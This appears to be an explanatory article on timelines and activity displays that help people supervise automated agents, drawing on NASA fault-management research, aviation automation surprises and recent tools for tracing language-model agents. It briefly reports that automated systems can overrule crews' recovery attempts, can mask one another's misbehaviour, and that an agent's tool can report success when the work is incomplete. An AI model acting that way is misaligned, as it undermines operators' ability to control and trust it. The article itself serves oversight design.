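# Timelines and activity displays for supervising automated agents

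## Why a list of messages is not enough

Timelines and activity displays show what an automated system has done over time, beside the state of the equipment, files or process it acts on. They are for people who no longer do a task themselves but are responsible for the software that does. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tried such displays since about 1991, at first for programs that manage faults in spacecraft. More recently, developers have built them for language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out with software tools. The person in charge often has a message list instead, which is a text log with one line per message, in order of arrival, and no other structure.

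The operator is the person responsible for an automated system's work, who watches it, checks it and intervenes. An automated agent is software that chooses and carries out actions by itself. Examples include an expert system (a program that applies hand-written rules) that switches pumps on a spacecraft and a language-model agent that rewrites a company's billing code. In supervisory control, a person directs and monitors automation that does the task itself. In air traffic control, this work would consist mainly of monitoring for deviations and stepping in when one occurs, according to *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers*. Automation takes over activities from people but also brings them new work, which developers often overlook. This work includes troubleshooting, which operators cannot do unless they can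 follow what the automation is doing.

### Nine lines from a cooling system

Take an invented case. A spacecraft has two coolant loops, A and B. A fault-management system, software that detects faults and reconfigures the equipment around them, looks after both. The operator on the ground receives this:

```
14:02:11   LOOP A      flow LOW
14:02:11   PUMP A      motor current HIGH
14:02:14   HEAT EXCH   outlet temperature HIGH
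14:02:15   FAULT MGR   reconfiguration COMPLETE
14:02:16   PUMP B      START
14:02:19   BAY 2       temperature HIGH
14:02:20   VALVE A1    CLOSED
14:02:31   PUMP A      motor current NORMAL
14:03:02   HEAT EXCH   outlet temperature HIGH
```

An operator who looks up at 14:03 will want to know what changed first. Low flow in loop A is at the top of the list, but the second message has the same time, and both times show only when the messages arrived. If the software reads the flow sensor every second and the motor current every ten, the current may have risen well before the flow fell. Each alarm also marks only when a value crossed a limit, so the list doesn't show a slow drift that began long before.

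The list also makes it hard to tell how the automation responded. "Reconfiguration complete" appears before the messages for the pump start and valve closure that presumably made up the reconfiguration. No message links either action to the fault that prompted it, and the valve could have closed because of a command from the fault manager or because of a second fault.

The operator can't tell from the list whether the response worked. Motor current in pump A has returned to normal, but the pump may have stopped, since a stopped pump draws no current. The heat exchanger's alarm appears twice. The second line may repeat the first, or the temperature may have dropped and climbed again, in which case loop B helped for half a minute and then stopped helping. Bay 2 went over its limit and no later line mentions it, but it may have cooled since, if the software sends no message when a bay cools.

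Suppose this is what happened. A filter in loop A had been clogging for forty minutes. The fault manager held the flow steady by running pump A faster and faster, and sent no message because the flow stayed within limits. At 14:02 the pump reached its top speed and the flow fell. The fault manager then stopped pump A, started pump B and shut loop A off. Loop B can carry only part of the heat, so bay 2 is still warming. All nine messages are true, but they leave out the first change, which was the clogging filter, and the fault manager's first response, which was to speed up pump A.

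An event is a change in the world or in the agent that matters to the operator. It is distinct from any message that reports it. The cooling example has five events: the filter clogged, the agent sped up the pump, the pump reached its limit and the flow fell, the agent switched loops, and the equipment warmed. Two of these events produced no message, and the switch of loops produced four.

Recording more does not by itself solve the problem. A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's steps, with inputs, outputs and any reasoning text. A trace of the fault manager would contain every speed command it sent to pump A, perhaps several hundred, each slightly higher than the last. The trace would include the missing event, but an operator with a warming equipment bay would have to read several hundred lines to find it.

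### The NASA case studies

One remedy is to print fewer lines. *Generic message management* (1990), which came out of work on spacecraft ground systems, described operators overloaded with advisory messages when several events occur together, and considered printing only the messages that summarize an event. But a summary message does not explain why the software generated it. A single line reading "loop A failed, loop B in use" would be shorter than the nine above, but the operator would have no way to judge it. The proposed tool was therefore meant to reduce overload, explain messages, and keep a historical log for spotting trends.

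Within a year, a broader study followed. *Making intelligent systems team players* (Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, 1991) evaluated intelligent fault-management systems that NASA was developing or using, to learn how designers should build such systems and their interfaces. The team came from NASA's Johnson Space Center, the MITRE Corporation, Ohio State University and Northwestern University, and included David Woods and Scott Potter of Ohio State. The study describes how fault management works in real time, gives recommendations and examples for interface design, and argues that developers should design the interaction with people as part of the intelligent system. A companion guide for designers, with the same title, identifies significant design problems in such systems and describes how they affect reliability as well as usability. It also makes its own recommendations for the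 problems that common design practice did not solve.

In the conference paper *Design for Interaction Between Humans and Intelligent Systems During Real-Time Fault Management*, Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery (1992) proposed treating the user as one subsystem in a distributed system of people and computers. Designers then have to work out which activities and information let these parties coordinate, and do this separately from choosing displays and controls.

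The operator needs to know which fault caused the fault manager to switch to cooling loop B and what the switch was meant to achieve. If the software doesn't record this information, the display can't show it, however its windows and colours are arranged.

Case studies like these can show that a problem exists, but not how much a different display would help, and the NASA work led to several candidates. The event-driven timeline, which dates from 1991, places events on a time axis, usually in parallel rows, and grows as they occur. In *Visualization of dynamic processes*, Potter, Woods and colleagues developed a display for aerospace fault management organised around functions. Later still, in *Situation Awareness of Onboard System Autonomy*, Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson paired the agents that run onboard equipment with software assistants that summarise the situation for people.

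### Observability

The fullest account of what happens when operators cannot follow their automation comes from airliners. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on conversations with pilots and instructors, surveys, incidents in airline service and simulator studies. Pilots who described incidents kept asking "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?" and "How did I get into this mode?" A mode is a setting that determines how the system interprets inputs and behaves, and flight automation can change its own mode based on pilot inputs, internal logic and sensed conditions.

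Such a change can start what Woods and Sarter call an automation surprise. The crew expects the automation to do one thing while it is set to do another, and for a while nothing seems wrong. Then the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun its descent, or through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. Crews generally discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, not from the displays that reported the automation's state, and by then they might have too little time left to recover. The risk was greatest when the automation acted without having just been instructed to, when the crew did not fully understand how it worked, and when feedback about its activities was weak.

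The information was usually somewhere on the flight deck. Woods and Sarter distinguish data availability, which means only that the data are present somewhere in some form, from observability, which concerns the mental work needed to extract meaning from them. They cite the mode labels on the main flight display as an example of poor observability. A pilot who stares at the labels will see a change, but telling pilots to stare harder generally does not work because other things in a changing environment compete for their attention. Woods and Sarter propose testing a display by whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. The nine-line list fails this test because nothing in it would lead an operator to suspect the filter, though one who already did could go and look for evidence.

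A message list also becomes harder to use when the operator most needs it. According to Woods and Sarter's escalation principle, people must handle more information to cope as trouble in the underlying process grows. A failure that spreads from one component to the next generates more messages, so the operator has more to read while other demands are also increasing.

The operator's goal is situation awareness, or knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow. Situation awareness is a state of the person, while observability depends on how well the display suits that person's job at that moment. A display can show every relevant number and still leave the operator with poor situation awareness.

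### Directability and three demands on a display

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that many combinations of people and automation perform adequately only because the people are resourceful enough to make up for machines that communicate poorly. They asked designers to build in observability and directability from the beginning. They defined observability as users' ability to follow what an agent is doing, anticipate what it will do next, and compare both with the state of the process. For example, "pump B started" describes only the agent, whereas "pump B started, and bay 2 is still warming" relates its action to the process. Directability means that users can redirect the agent fluently when they see a need to intervene.

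A display can supply the first property without the second. As Woods and Sarter pointed out, operators then know what is wrong with the agent's solution but can do nothing about it short of taking over completely. In the cooling case, the operator may want the fault manager to keep loop B running and switch off some of the equipment in bay 2. If the only command is "manual", they must run both loops by hand during a fault. Laboratory work suggests they would do this badly. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites experiments by Wickens and Kessel in which operators removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately.

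As to what an observable display should look like, Woods and Sarter set three demands.

The display should be event-based, or "transition-oriented", so that it gives better feedback about changes than a readout of current settings can. For the cooling loop, it should mark when the fault manager began to speed up pump A, and show the switch of loops as a single change with its cause.

The display should also show what is expected to happen. Most displays of automation showed only the current configuration, whereas pilots needed to see what should happen next and when. The cooling operator at 14:03 would learn more from a projection that bay 2 will reach its shutdown temperature in eleven minutes than from a message that the bay is hot. Knowing that the fault manager will cut power to the bay at that point would help even more.

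The third demand is that the display be pattern-based, so that the operator can spot something abnormal at a glance without reading each value and combining them mentally. For example, a display could plot pump speed above coolant flow for the past hour. If speed was rising while flow stayed flat, an engineer would recognise that the pump was working harder for the same result, and could do so half an hour before any alarm. Such a display should help because the same problem takes different mental work when it is presented in a different form, a much-reproduced finding in cognitive science called the representation effect.

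Woods and Sarter's example of a successful display is the moving map, which shows the aircraft's horizontal route, its present position and what lies ahead. Pilots can check it quickly and see trouble coming. They had no equivalent for vertical navigation. Woods and Sarter thought pilots needed some form of vertical profile display, but that it would be much harder to design because the problem has four dimensions.

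Silent compensation, as with the pump, is also a known hazard in aircraft. When ice or engine trouble makes the lift on the two wings unequal, automation can correct for it without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew then takes over late and unprepared. A human colleague at the controls would have mentioned that the plane was taking more and more effort to fly.

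Making software do the same is difficult. Simple threshold alarms tend to come too early or too late, and a tone that sounds whenever the automation adjusts anything soon becomes a nuisance. Woods and Sarter wanted feedback that escalates in stages as the automation moves towards an extreme. They also warned against adding a separate indicator for each new problem, because this adds data without giving a better view of it.

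There is good evidence about how crews lose track of automation, but much thinner evidence about how to prevent it. Woods and Sarter derived their three demands from failures and proposed them for manufacturers, airlines and researchers to prototype and test. They report no experiment comparing a display that meets the demands with one that does not.

### Eighteen incidents and accidents

More than twenty years later, *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) gave much the same diagnosis, using aviation examples in which the interface left the flight crew with an incomplete or wrong understanding of what the automation was doing. Some safety events of this kind happen when the automation works exactly as designed, so an alarm that fires only on malfunction would miss them.

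In *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*, Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-examined eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, focusing on the automation in each case. They traced how mismatches between the people, the roles given to machines and the actual situation developed and were resolved. Woods (2025) sets out their findings in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, and several closely match the cooling list. Changes in the configuration of automation can be hidden from flight crews or poorly communicated to them. The cues available to a crew can be ambiguous, unreliable or otherwise insufficient for diagnosing what the automation is doing wrong, and too many alerts can obscure the critical ones. One automated system can also mask another's misbehaviour, much as the fault manager masked the clogged filter.

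Hidden changes and ambiguous cues still contribute to aviation incidents and accidents, even though the industry has studied the problem for decades. These cases cannot show how often such conditions lead to an incident or accident, because they exclude flights where crews faced the same conditions and coped.

A better display would not have solved every problem in the study either. Rayo and colleagues found that automated systems can counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to recover, which is a failure of directability, and that erroneous sensor data can set off misbehaviour that crews struggle to understand. A timeline fed by a faulty sensor would show the wrong value, even if the layout was clear and the events were in the right order. Woods connects this with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which act according to their model of the world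 and cannot detect when the world differs from it. A log drawn only from the agent's model would contain the same error, which is a strong reason to show the agent's actions beside independent measurements of the process.

The study also discusses people who monitor automation that monitors other automation, which creates new demands for observability. Woods lists possible responses, including What's Next Diagrams, which show what the software agents will do next.

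### The operator's four tasks

Operators need to know what changed, what the agent did and whether it worked. They need this information at four different moments, and a display that works well for one may help little with another. The first is live monitoring, when the agent is running and the operator can still steer it. The difficulty here is noticing an important change without staring at the screen for hours.

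The operator who looked up at 14:03 was returning after an absence. In that position, the situation has changed and may change again at any second, and catching up takes attention away from what is happening now.

Operators are usually under less time pressure when they check finished work. The language-model agent has handed over its changes to the billing code, the result looks plausible, and the operator must decide whether to accept it, often with no alarm indicating where to look.

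The remaining task is finding the cause of a failure, which begins once somebody knows that the outcome is wrong. The operator works backwards through the trace from the visible damage to the step that led to it, which may be hundreds of steps earlier and may have looked harmless when the agent took it.

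## Choosing and recording the events

A display can show only what software has recorded, so its builder has to decide what to record before designing the layout. Software for language-model agents can record nearly everything the agent reads and writes, but an operator still may not be able to tell which steps depended on others, or whether an action worked.

### One tool call

Suppose the agent working on the billing code has to convert stored prices from euros to cents. It calls a tool, a function that the surrounding software runs on its behalf, and the tool runs a conversion script on the price database. An event record for this call needs eight fields:

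| Field | Meaning | Entry for this call |
|---|---|---|
| Time | when the action began | 10:42:07 |
| Duration | how long it lasted | 41 seconds |
| Actor | who or what acted | billing agent |
| Action | what the actor did | ran the script `convert_prices` |
| Target | what the action was meant to change | price table, billing database |
| Result | what the tool returned | "finished, no errors" |
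| Parent step | the larger step it served | step 31, "store all prices in cents" |
| Evidence | a separate observation of the effect | query at 10:42:55: 48,210 of 48,655 prices converted |

In this invented case, the script finished without an error, but the evidence shows that 445 prices are still in euros. An operator who saw only the result would have missed the problem.

The recorded time should be when the action happened, not when a message about it arrived. For a sensor reading, the record should also include the interval between readings, so the display can show how uncertain the time is. An action still running has a start time but no duration yet, and the operator needs to see that it is unfinished.

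The actor in a recorded event may also be a person. In *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues describe a year-long NASA test of automated water recycling. Engineers sometimes had to step in by hand, and they commonly told each other about it by phone and email. If the record had covered only the software's actions, a colleague reading it later could have found a valve in a new position with no sign of who moved it.

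### Spans

Software engineers already have a structure that holds most of these fields. A span is the record of one operation, with its name, its start and end times, and the identifier of the operation that started it. Spans therefore nest. The price conversion might produce these:

```
invoke_agent billing-agent            94 s
    chat model-x                       6 s
    execute_tool convert_prices       41 s
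    chat model-x                       7 s
    execute_tool run_tests            35 s
    chat model-x                       5 s
```

Each "chat" span is a call to the language model, which returns either a tool request or a reply. A display can show the run as a single 94-second bar and let the operator open it to see the five operations inside.

The operation names in this example come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require the span for an agent's run to include the operation name, the model provider and, if the run failed, an error type. The span also includes the agent's name, identifier and version when they are available. Developers have to opt in to record the chat history that the model received, so those who keep the defaults may find after a failure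 that they have no record of what the agent had read.

These conventions are not finished. Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, where they still had the status "Development" and, as of 21 August, no official release. Field names have also changed. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry also tells developers of existing recording software not to switch to newer conventions by default, so two agents in the same company may report the same fact under different names. Display builders should store the convention version with each record and translate old names when the data arrives.

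An earlier version of the conventions logged every message as a separate event. Greptime explains that long conversations produced too many events, and that these were hard to search and connect, which is much the same problem as with the message list.

Some commercial displays already depend on spans. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, uses span names to identify the type of each operation in its Agent Timeline. Honeycomb tells developers to pass the error status of a failed tool call up to the parent span. An operator can then see that something inside a collapsed bar went wrong. But if the agent retried the call and succeeded, the bar could still look like a failure, so the display should also show how the run ended.

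### Which step used which result

A parent link shows which operation started another, but not where an operation got its data. In the billing run, the conversion and the tests have the same parent, and the spans don't record whether the tests used the converted prices.

The order of events does not establish which ones depend on each other. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTTRAILS* that a tool call may use a file produced many steps earlier, while two neighbouring calls may be unrelated. Agents' logs rarely link a result explicitly to the steps that used it. An operator who reads backwards from a wrong invoice will pass many steps that had no part in producing it.

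AgentTrails, a prototype from New York University, reconstructs these links from a finished log. It builds a graph whose nodes are tool calls and their inputs and outputs, such as files, tables and returned values. Linking a call to its own output is easy because the log pairs each call with its response, but linking that output to a later call that used it is difficult.

The software first looks for exact matches. It collects the strings that identify each output, for example a filename, a storage identifier or a web address. Let K(e) be the set of strings that identify an output e, and R(c) the set of references in the arguments of a later call c. The software links e to c when

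K(e) ∩ R(c) ≠ ∅

that is, when the two sets have at least one string in common. If one call returned a file named `prices_march.csv` and a call thirty steps later has that filename among its arguments, the software links them. Links can run only forwards in time. An agent that goes round in a loop therefore appears in the graph as a series of repeated calls.

Exact matching misses many links. For example, an agent may read a tax rate from a table and type it into a query without naming the table again. AgentTrails therefore also looks for shared values, search terms and column names, and stores these matches as candidate links. A language model then receives the draft graph and the candidates and proposes edits. The software rejects any edit that refers to a nonexistent node, runs backwards in time or breaks the rules about which nodes may connect. Exact links, candidates and the model's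 edits remain distinguishable, so a display could draw the exact links as solid lines and the rest as dashed ones.

In one demonstration, an agent calculated a transition frequency for a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The graph showed that several independent quantities were used to calculate a single constant. Two energy calculations used that constant, and the final frequency was calculated from their results. In the raw log, related calls could be far apart, and the purpose of each number was hard to find in the tools' output. Someone who doubted the final frequency could use the graph to go straight to the constant that all the later calculations depended on.

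So far there is little evidence about how accurate the links are. Wu and colleagues marked 234 true links by hand in ten logs and call their early results promising, but they give no accuracy figures, and their full evaluation is still under way. They have not assessed very long logs. Even a correct link shows only that a call referred to an earlier result, not that the result was wrong or that it changed what the agent did.

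Builders who control the agent's software can avoid some of this guesswork by giving every result an identifier and passing that identifier along with the data. This works well for tools, whose inputs are explicit, but less well for the language model, which often receives the whole conversation so far with each call. A complete list of the model's inputs would then include almost every earlier step.

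### Deciding what matters

A complete record is too long to show. The fault manager's trace holds several hundred speed commands, and somebody has to decide how much of it to show the operator. A common approach is to give each type of message a level of importance and hide the lower levels.

Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) argue in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* that this cannot work reliably, because the importance of a piece of data depends on the situation and on the person reading it. Their example is a message that valve X is closed. On its own, the message reports the state of a component. If the valve should be open in the current mode of operation, the message indicates a fault. It may also mean that the plant can no longer supply reservoir H by a particular route, or that a transfer in progress has been disrupted. How much this matters depends on whether another route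 is available and whether the plant needs reservoir H at that moment.

The meaning of an alarm also depends on what the operator has already done. During normal running, it may be the first sign of trouble, but after the operator has diagnosed a fault and begun to correct it, the same alarm may mean that the diagnosis was wrong.

A fixed filter discards data that are usually unimportant, even when they matter. Woods and colleagues cite a nuclear accident scenario that is difficult because the critical reading is normally unimportant. Data can also become important after they arrive. Reports of Laurent Kabila's ties to the leaders of Uganda and Rwanda would have seemed minor until he emerged as the leader of the rebellion in Zaire in 1997. If a filter had discarded those reports on arrival, analysts could not have retrieved them.

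Users must already suspect that hidden data matter before they will call them up, which weakens the common defense of filters that users can always retrieve what was hidden. Software that chooses what to show faces the same difficulty because it must also take the context into account. In the mid-1980s, diagnostic programs connected to live sensor data tried to explain every change and were quickly overwhelmed. Their developers had to add a layer that picked out only unexpected changes and expected changes that failed to occur.

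Woods and colleagues would rather organise data than remove them. A computer can extract events from the stream of readings, set each reading beside related ones, and mark where the process departs from what somebody expected. They admit that these methods can fail, because expectations may be hard to compute and a display may use the wrong model of the process for the situation. They draw on earlier studies of control rooms, cockpits and operating theatres, and do not estimate how much better an operator would do with organised data. Still, the cases are enough to show that a filter that permanently discards data is a bad choice.

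### Events for life-support engineers

NASA's Johnson Space Center developed control software that ran for months without constant supervision. In late 1997, one of these systems moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between a crew habitat and a chamber of growing wheat. In earlier tests, engineers had staffed the console for two eight-hour shifts a day. With the new software, Schreckenghost and colleagues report, routine supervision usually took six to eight hours a week, with extra time for burning waste and for harvests. The automation, rather than the display, saved those hours. But because engineers looked in only occasionally, as in the later water test, when they checked three or four times a day, they needed the software to record events that had started and ended between checks.

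The software also described the plant in terms suited to control rather than to people. It used the name v0102 for what engineers called the blower valve. Engineers thought in terms of operating modes, each of which corresponded to a set of state changes. The control software did not need these modes and so did not represent them, and a log taken directly from the agent would have left them out. The developers argued that the interface should translate the software's terms into the engineers' terms.

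*Aiding Collaboration Among Humans and Complex Software Agents*, by Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, describes the group's Distributed Collaboration and Interaction system, which added a program called the Event Detection Assistant. It searched the water system's control data for patterns that engineers cared about, for instance when analysing a fault or judging performance. When it found one, it broadcast a new event, worded at a level of abstraction suited to people. Another program selected the recipients. The engineer with first responsibility for the water system received a prominent notice of an important anomaly, while the backup engineer's copy went into a log without interrupting their work. A Situation Viewer summarised complex situations by combining separate events with continuous readings at several levels of detail.

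The same method would help with the cooling loop. A rule that detects ten minutes of rising pump speed with steady flow would combine hundreds of commands into one event, "pump A working harder to hold flow".

But somebody has to write the rule in advance. If the fault manager had kept the flow steady by opening a bypass valve, this rule would not have matched and the blockage would have stayed hidden. Life-support engineers met similar surprises when microbes clogged the water processor and nutrient leaching killed part of the wheat crop. Martin and colleagues designed a service that would let users define their own temporary events, but their prototype did not yet include it.

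A builder can limit the damage by keeping the full record and building the grouped events from it. Each grouped event should open to show the entries it combines. Activity that matches no rule should still appear in the display, perhaps as a grey band showing the number of commands, so that an unusual burst is visible even if nobody foresaw it.

Links back to the record matter even more when a language model does the grouping. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. Some of the systems summarise an agent's work in layers. DiLLS, for example, moves from the overall plan down to individual operations. The survey warns that the same log can yield different groups and labels depending on how the software or the analyst divides it. An operator who doubts a summary must therefore be able to check it against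 the original entries.

### The agent's report and independent evidence

After the price conversion, the agent might tell the operator that all prices are now in cents. The tool reported that the script finished without errors. The database query found 445 prices still in euros. The record should hold all three statements, each with its source, because the operator needs to see that they disagree. If the software merges them into a single "success", the record no longer shows the disagreement.

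NASA's life-support controllers collected this kind of evidence as part of normal operation. Each procedure combined commands with monitoring steps that confirmed the commands' effects. Schreckenghost and colleagues wanted this information kept so that engineers could relate each control action to its intended and actual effects. For the cooling loop, this would mean storing the command to start pump B, the intention to cool bay 2, and the bay's temperature over the following minutes.

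Effects often arrive late, as that example shows. The evidence field therefore needs its own timestamp and a way to show that nobody has checked yet. If an empty field looks the same as a confirmed one, the operator will tend to assume the action worked. Evidence can also be wrong, so the record should name the sensor or query that supplied it.

Current research systems for language-model agents seldom go this far. According to Wang and colleagues, most record from inside the agent's software, while a smaller number observe it from outside, for example at a gateway between the agent and its tools. One of the latter, AgentSight, uses probes in the operating system to monitor the agent's exchanges with the language model and its effects on the computer. Outside recording can catch actions that the agent's own log misses, but somebody then has to work out which step caused each one, whereas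 inside recording can capture the step. Only a few systems combine the two, although an operator needs both to compare an action with its effect.

The survey also found that the systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer record the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. They capture exchanges between agents less consistently than the calls made by a single agent. When logs from several sources are converted into one format, the same label may still mean different things in each. These findings describe published research, mostly from major conferences and journals, so companies may log more or less in their own products.

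Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that a delay agreed that year had moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for systems in the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 12 does not require anyone to display the events, so a provider could satisfy it with a log file that no operator can follow.

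## Arranging events on a time axis

Potter and Woods proposed the event-driven timeline in their 1991 paper, *Event Driven Timeline Displays: Beyond Message Lists in Human-Intelligent System Interaction*. They wanted it to replace message lists. This kind of timeline starts from event records, like the one for the price conversion, and puts each event in a lane, or row, by type. The example below is invented and does not reproduce their design.

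### Twelve messages in four lanes

Suppose that the spacecraft is running on coolant loop B, and a controller adjusts pump B to keep equipment bay 2 below 27 °C. The controller has two modes. In AUTO it changes the pump's speed as needed. In HOLD it leaves the speed alone, so that the operator can have a sensor calibrated without the pump reacting to false readings. In a little over twenty-one minutes, the operator receives these messages:

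```
08:51:00   BAY 2        temperature above 27 C
08:51:04   PUMP B       speed raised to 70%
08:54:30   BAY 2        temperature below 27 C
08:58:10   OPERATOR     calibrate flow sensor
08:58:12   CONTROLLER   mode HOLD
08:58:15   CONTROLLER   calibration started
09:00:45   CONTROLLER   calibration finished
09:03:20   BAY 2        temperature above 27 C
09:09:50   BAY 2        temperature above 30 C
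09:12:20   OPERATOR     set mode AUTO
09:12:22   CONTROLLER   mode AUTO
09:12:26   PUMP B       speed raised to 85%
```

Here are the same messages in four lanes, with one character for each half minute:

```
                   08:50   08:54   08:58   09:02   09:06   09:10   09:14
Process state      ..=======.................=============#########
Automation action    S             CCCCC                       S
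Automation mode    AUTO------------HOLD------------------------AUTO
Operator input                     o                           o
```

In the top lane, a dot means the bay is below 27 °C, an equals sign means it is above 27 °C, and a hash mark means it is above 30 °C. An S marks a change of pump speed, a row of Cs marks the calibration, and an o marks a command from the operator.

The bay goes above 27 °C twice. The first time, there is an S directly below the start of the warm period, because the controller raised the pump speed after 4 seconds. The second time, the action lane stays empty for 9 minutes and 6 seconds because the controller was in HOLD, as the mode lane shows. It went into HOLD for the calibration and stayed there for more than eleven minutes after the calibration finished, until the operator set it back to AUTO.

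A careful reader of the list could find the nine-minute gap by subtracting times, but the list has no line for a response that never came. On a time axis, the gap is visible as empty space. This difference matters most while the problem is still happening. At 09:08, the last line of the list is the report that the bay is above 27 °C, unchanged since it arrived. On the timeline, the warm period has been growing for nearly five minutes with nothing beneath it. An operator who noticed this could have stepped in before the bay reached 30 °C.

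The gap looks wrong only to someone who knows that the controller normally responds within seconds. A builder who knows how long a normal response takes can help by drawing an empty outline where the response was due. At the scale of half a minute per character, the first warm period and the controller's response to it begin in the same column, so the operator would have to zoom in to see which came first.

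The process and action lanes are adjacent so that the operator can compare them, as Christoffersen and Woods recommend. Mode has its own lane because a mode lasts, while the list shows the change to HOLD only once and the operator has to remember it from then on. The operator's lane separates what the controller did on its own from what somebody told it to do. Here it also shows that the trouble began with the operator's request for a calibration.

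### What a lane should hold

The four lanes sort events by kind. A builder could instead give each actor a lane. Suppose the billing agent hands its tests to a second agent while a third writes the documentation. With one lane per agent, the operator can see which agents are idle and whether two were changing the same file at once. But the test runs may be scattered over three lanes, so an untested change is harder to notice. Lanes by kind therefore suit a single agent. When there are several, it is better to use lanes by actor, perhaps with colour to mark the kind of action.

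A lane can also follow one subject, whoever acted on it. *LifeLines*, by Plaisant, Milash and colleagues, presents such a display for medical and court records. Each medical condition or legal case has its own line on a one-screen overview, and icons mark single events such as a visit to a doctor. For the billing work, one lane might hold everything that happened to the price table and another everything that happened to the invoices. André, Wilson and schraefel point out in *Continuum* that when related items are on separate rows, LifeLines offers only colour to connect them, so users must make the link themselves.

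Potter and colleagues organised their 1992 display around functions, meaning what equipment is for, such as carrying heat away from a bay, rather than the pumps and valves that do it. They built the display for the thermal control system of NASA's planned space station, Freedom, as part of a set of tools for cooperation between people and diagnostic software. According to the paper's abstract, a key result was the potential of such displays as a framework for showing information in the software that would otherwise be hidden. The abstract reports no trial with operators.

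Lanes can also represent functions. In the earlier fault, the fault manager stopped pump A and started pump B. With one lane per component, activity stops in pump A's lane and starts in pump B's, and the operator has to work out whether bay 2 was still getting enough cooling. A lane called "keep bay 2 cool" would continue through the switch. It would show the bay's temperature, the running pump and the controller's mode, so the operator could see that the bay kept warming after loop B took over. However, someone has to describe the system's functions in advance, and a pump that serves two functions has to appear in two lanes.

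### Elapsed time or step order

*Timelines Revisited* (Brehmer, Lee and colleagues, 2017) divides timeline design into representation, scale and layout. The lanes are part of the layout. A straight line from left to right is an adequate representation for most operators' displays. Scale is harder to choose because the axis can show either elapsed time, where distance represents duration, or step order, where every step has the same width however long it took.

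Suppose an agent takes forty steps of 2 seconds each and waits once for 18 minutes, say for a test server to become free. A step-order axis has 41 entries of equal width, so the share that goes to the wait is

1 / 41 ≈ 2.4 percent

On an elapsed-time axis, the wait's share is its length divided by the length of the whole run, both in seconds:

(18 × 60) / (40 × 2 + 18 × 60) = 1,080 / 1,160 ≈ 93 percent

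On a chart 1,200 pixels wide, the elapsed-time axis leaves about 2 pixels for each step, which is too narrow to label or click. The step-order axis gives each step 29 pixels, but the 18 minutes when the agent was stuck also get 29 pixels, the same width as listing a directory.

An elapsed-time axis is better when the process keeps changing while the agent does nothing. In the cooling example, the controller's second response took about 136 times as long as its first. If the twelve messages were equally spaced, it would appear to take only four times as long, because the first response would come one step after the bay went above 27 °C and the second four steps after. An elapsed-time axis can also show a continuous measurement, such as the bay's temperature, directly above the agent's actions.

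Arranging events in step order suits someone who wants to know how an agent did a task, especially once the work is finished. It also makes two runs easier to compare when one was on a slower machine.

Some displays stretch one part of the axis and squeeze another. André and colleagues describe TimeSlider, whose scale is exponential at the ends to fit a long period into a small space. They also cite a warning by Richter and colleagues that people interpret data less well on a non-linear scale. A safer compromise is to keep the scale even and replace the long wait with a visible break labeled "18 min". If the break takes up a tenth of the 1,200 pixels, each of the forty steps gets 27 pixels. The break has to run through every lane, and the builder should not cut out a stretch in which the process was changing.

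### Agent ATO

Kawamoto, Higo and Kula (2026), in *Agent ATO*, arrange the activity of coding agents by step order. Their display reads the event log of an agent called Pi and draws a row of small rectangles, ordered from left to right, with one for each language model response and the tool calls it triggered. They call this a timeline but state that it does not represent elapsed time or duration, so a ten-minute test run and a one-second file search look equally long. The user has to click on a rectangle to open a panel with the timing and the tool output.

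Four filtered rows appear below the full sequence, one each for finding files, reading them, writing to them, and running things such as tests and builds. Each row repeats the whole sequence, with the matching interactions in colour and the rest in grey. An edit has the same horizontal position in every row, so a reader can check whether a test followed it without losing their place. The software sorts the interactions by matching commands against fixed rules. An interaction that fits several categories gets a blend of their colours.

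Underneath, a graph shows how many tokens each interaction used, separating those the model wrote from those that tools returned. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and companies usually charge by the token.

Kawamoto and colleagues tried the display on two real bugs, running the agent ten times on each with the same prompt. The first bug was in Immich, a photo manager, where an album returned to an outdated order after the user opened a picture. Four of the ten runs took a similar approach and changed overlapping parts of the code. In one of these, the agent repeatedly edited and tested. Several steps came between its first edit and its first test, while later tests immediately followed edits, which suggests that the agent first had to find out how to run the right test. In another run, the agent made several edits and tested none of them, a difference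 that could not be seen by comparing only the final code.

The second bug was in Metabase, a data-analysis program, where a settings panel scrolled when it should not have. Two runs used a great many tokens, for different reasons. In one, the highest peaks came from the model's output, and in the log for the largest, the agent repeatedly reconsidered competing repairs. In the other, the peaks came from large files that the agent had read. A developer might tell the agent to pick a repair and carry on in the first case, and to read only the part of a file it needs in the second.

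These cases show that the display contains useful differences between runs. But the tool's designers selected the runs and interpreted the pictures themselves, so the cases leave open whether an operator would find those differences, or find them faster than in the log. No one has yet tested the tool with users. Kawamoto and colleagues did not assess whether the agent had fixed the bugs or measure how often the rules sort an interaction correctly. Sorting errors could be serious, because a well-tested run will look untested if the project has an unusual test command that the rules don't cover.

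### Points and bars

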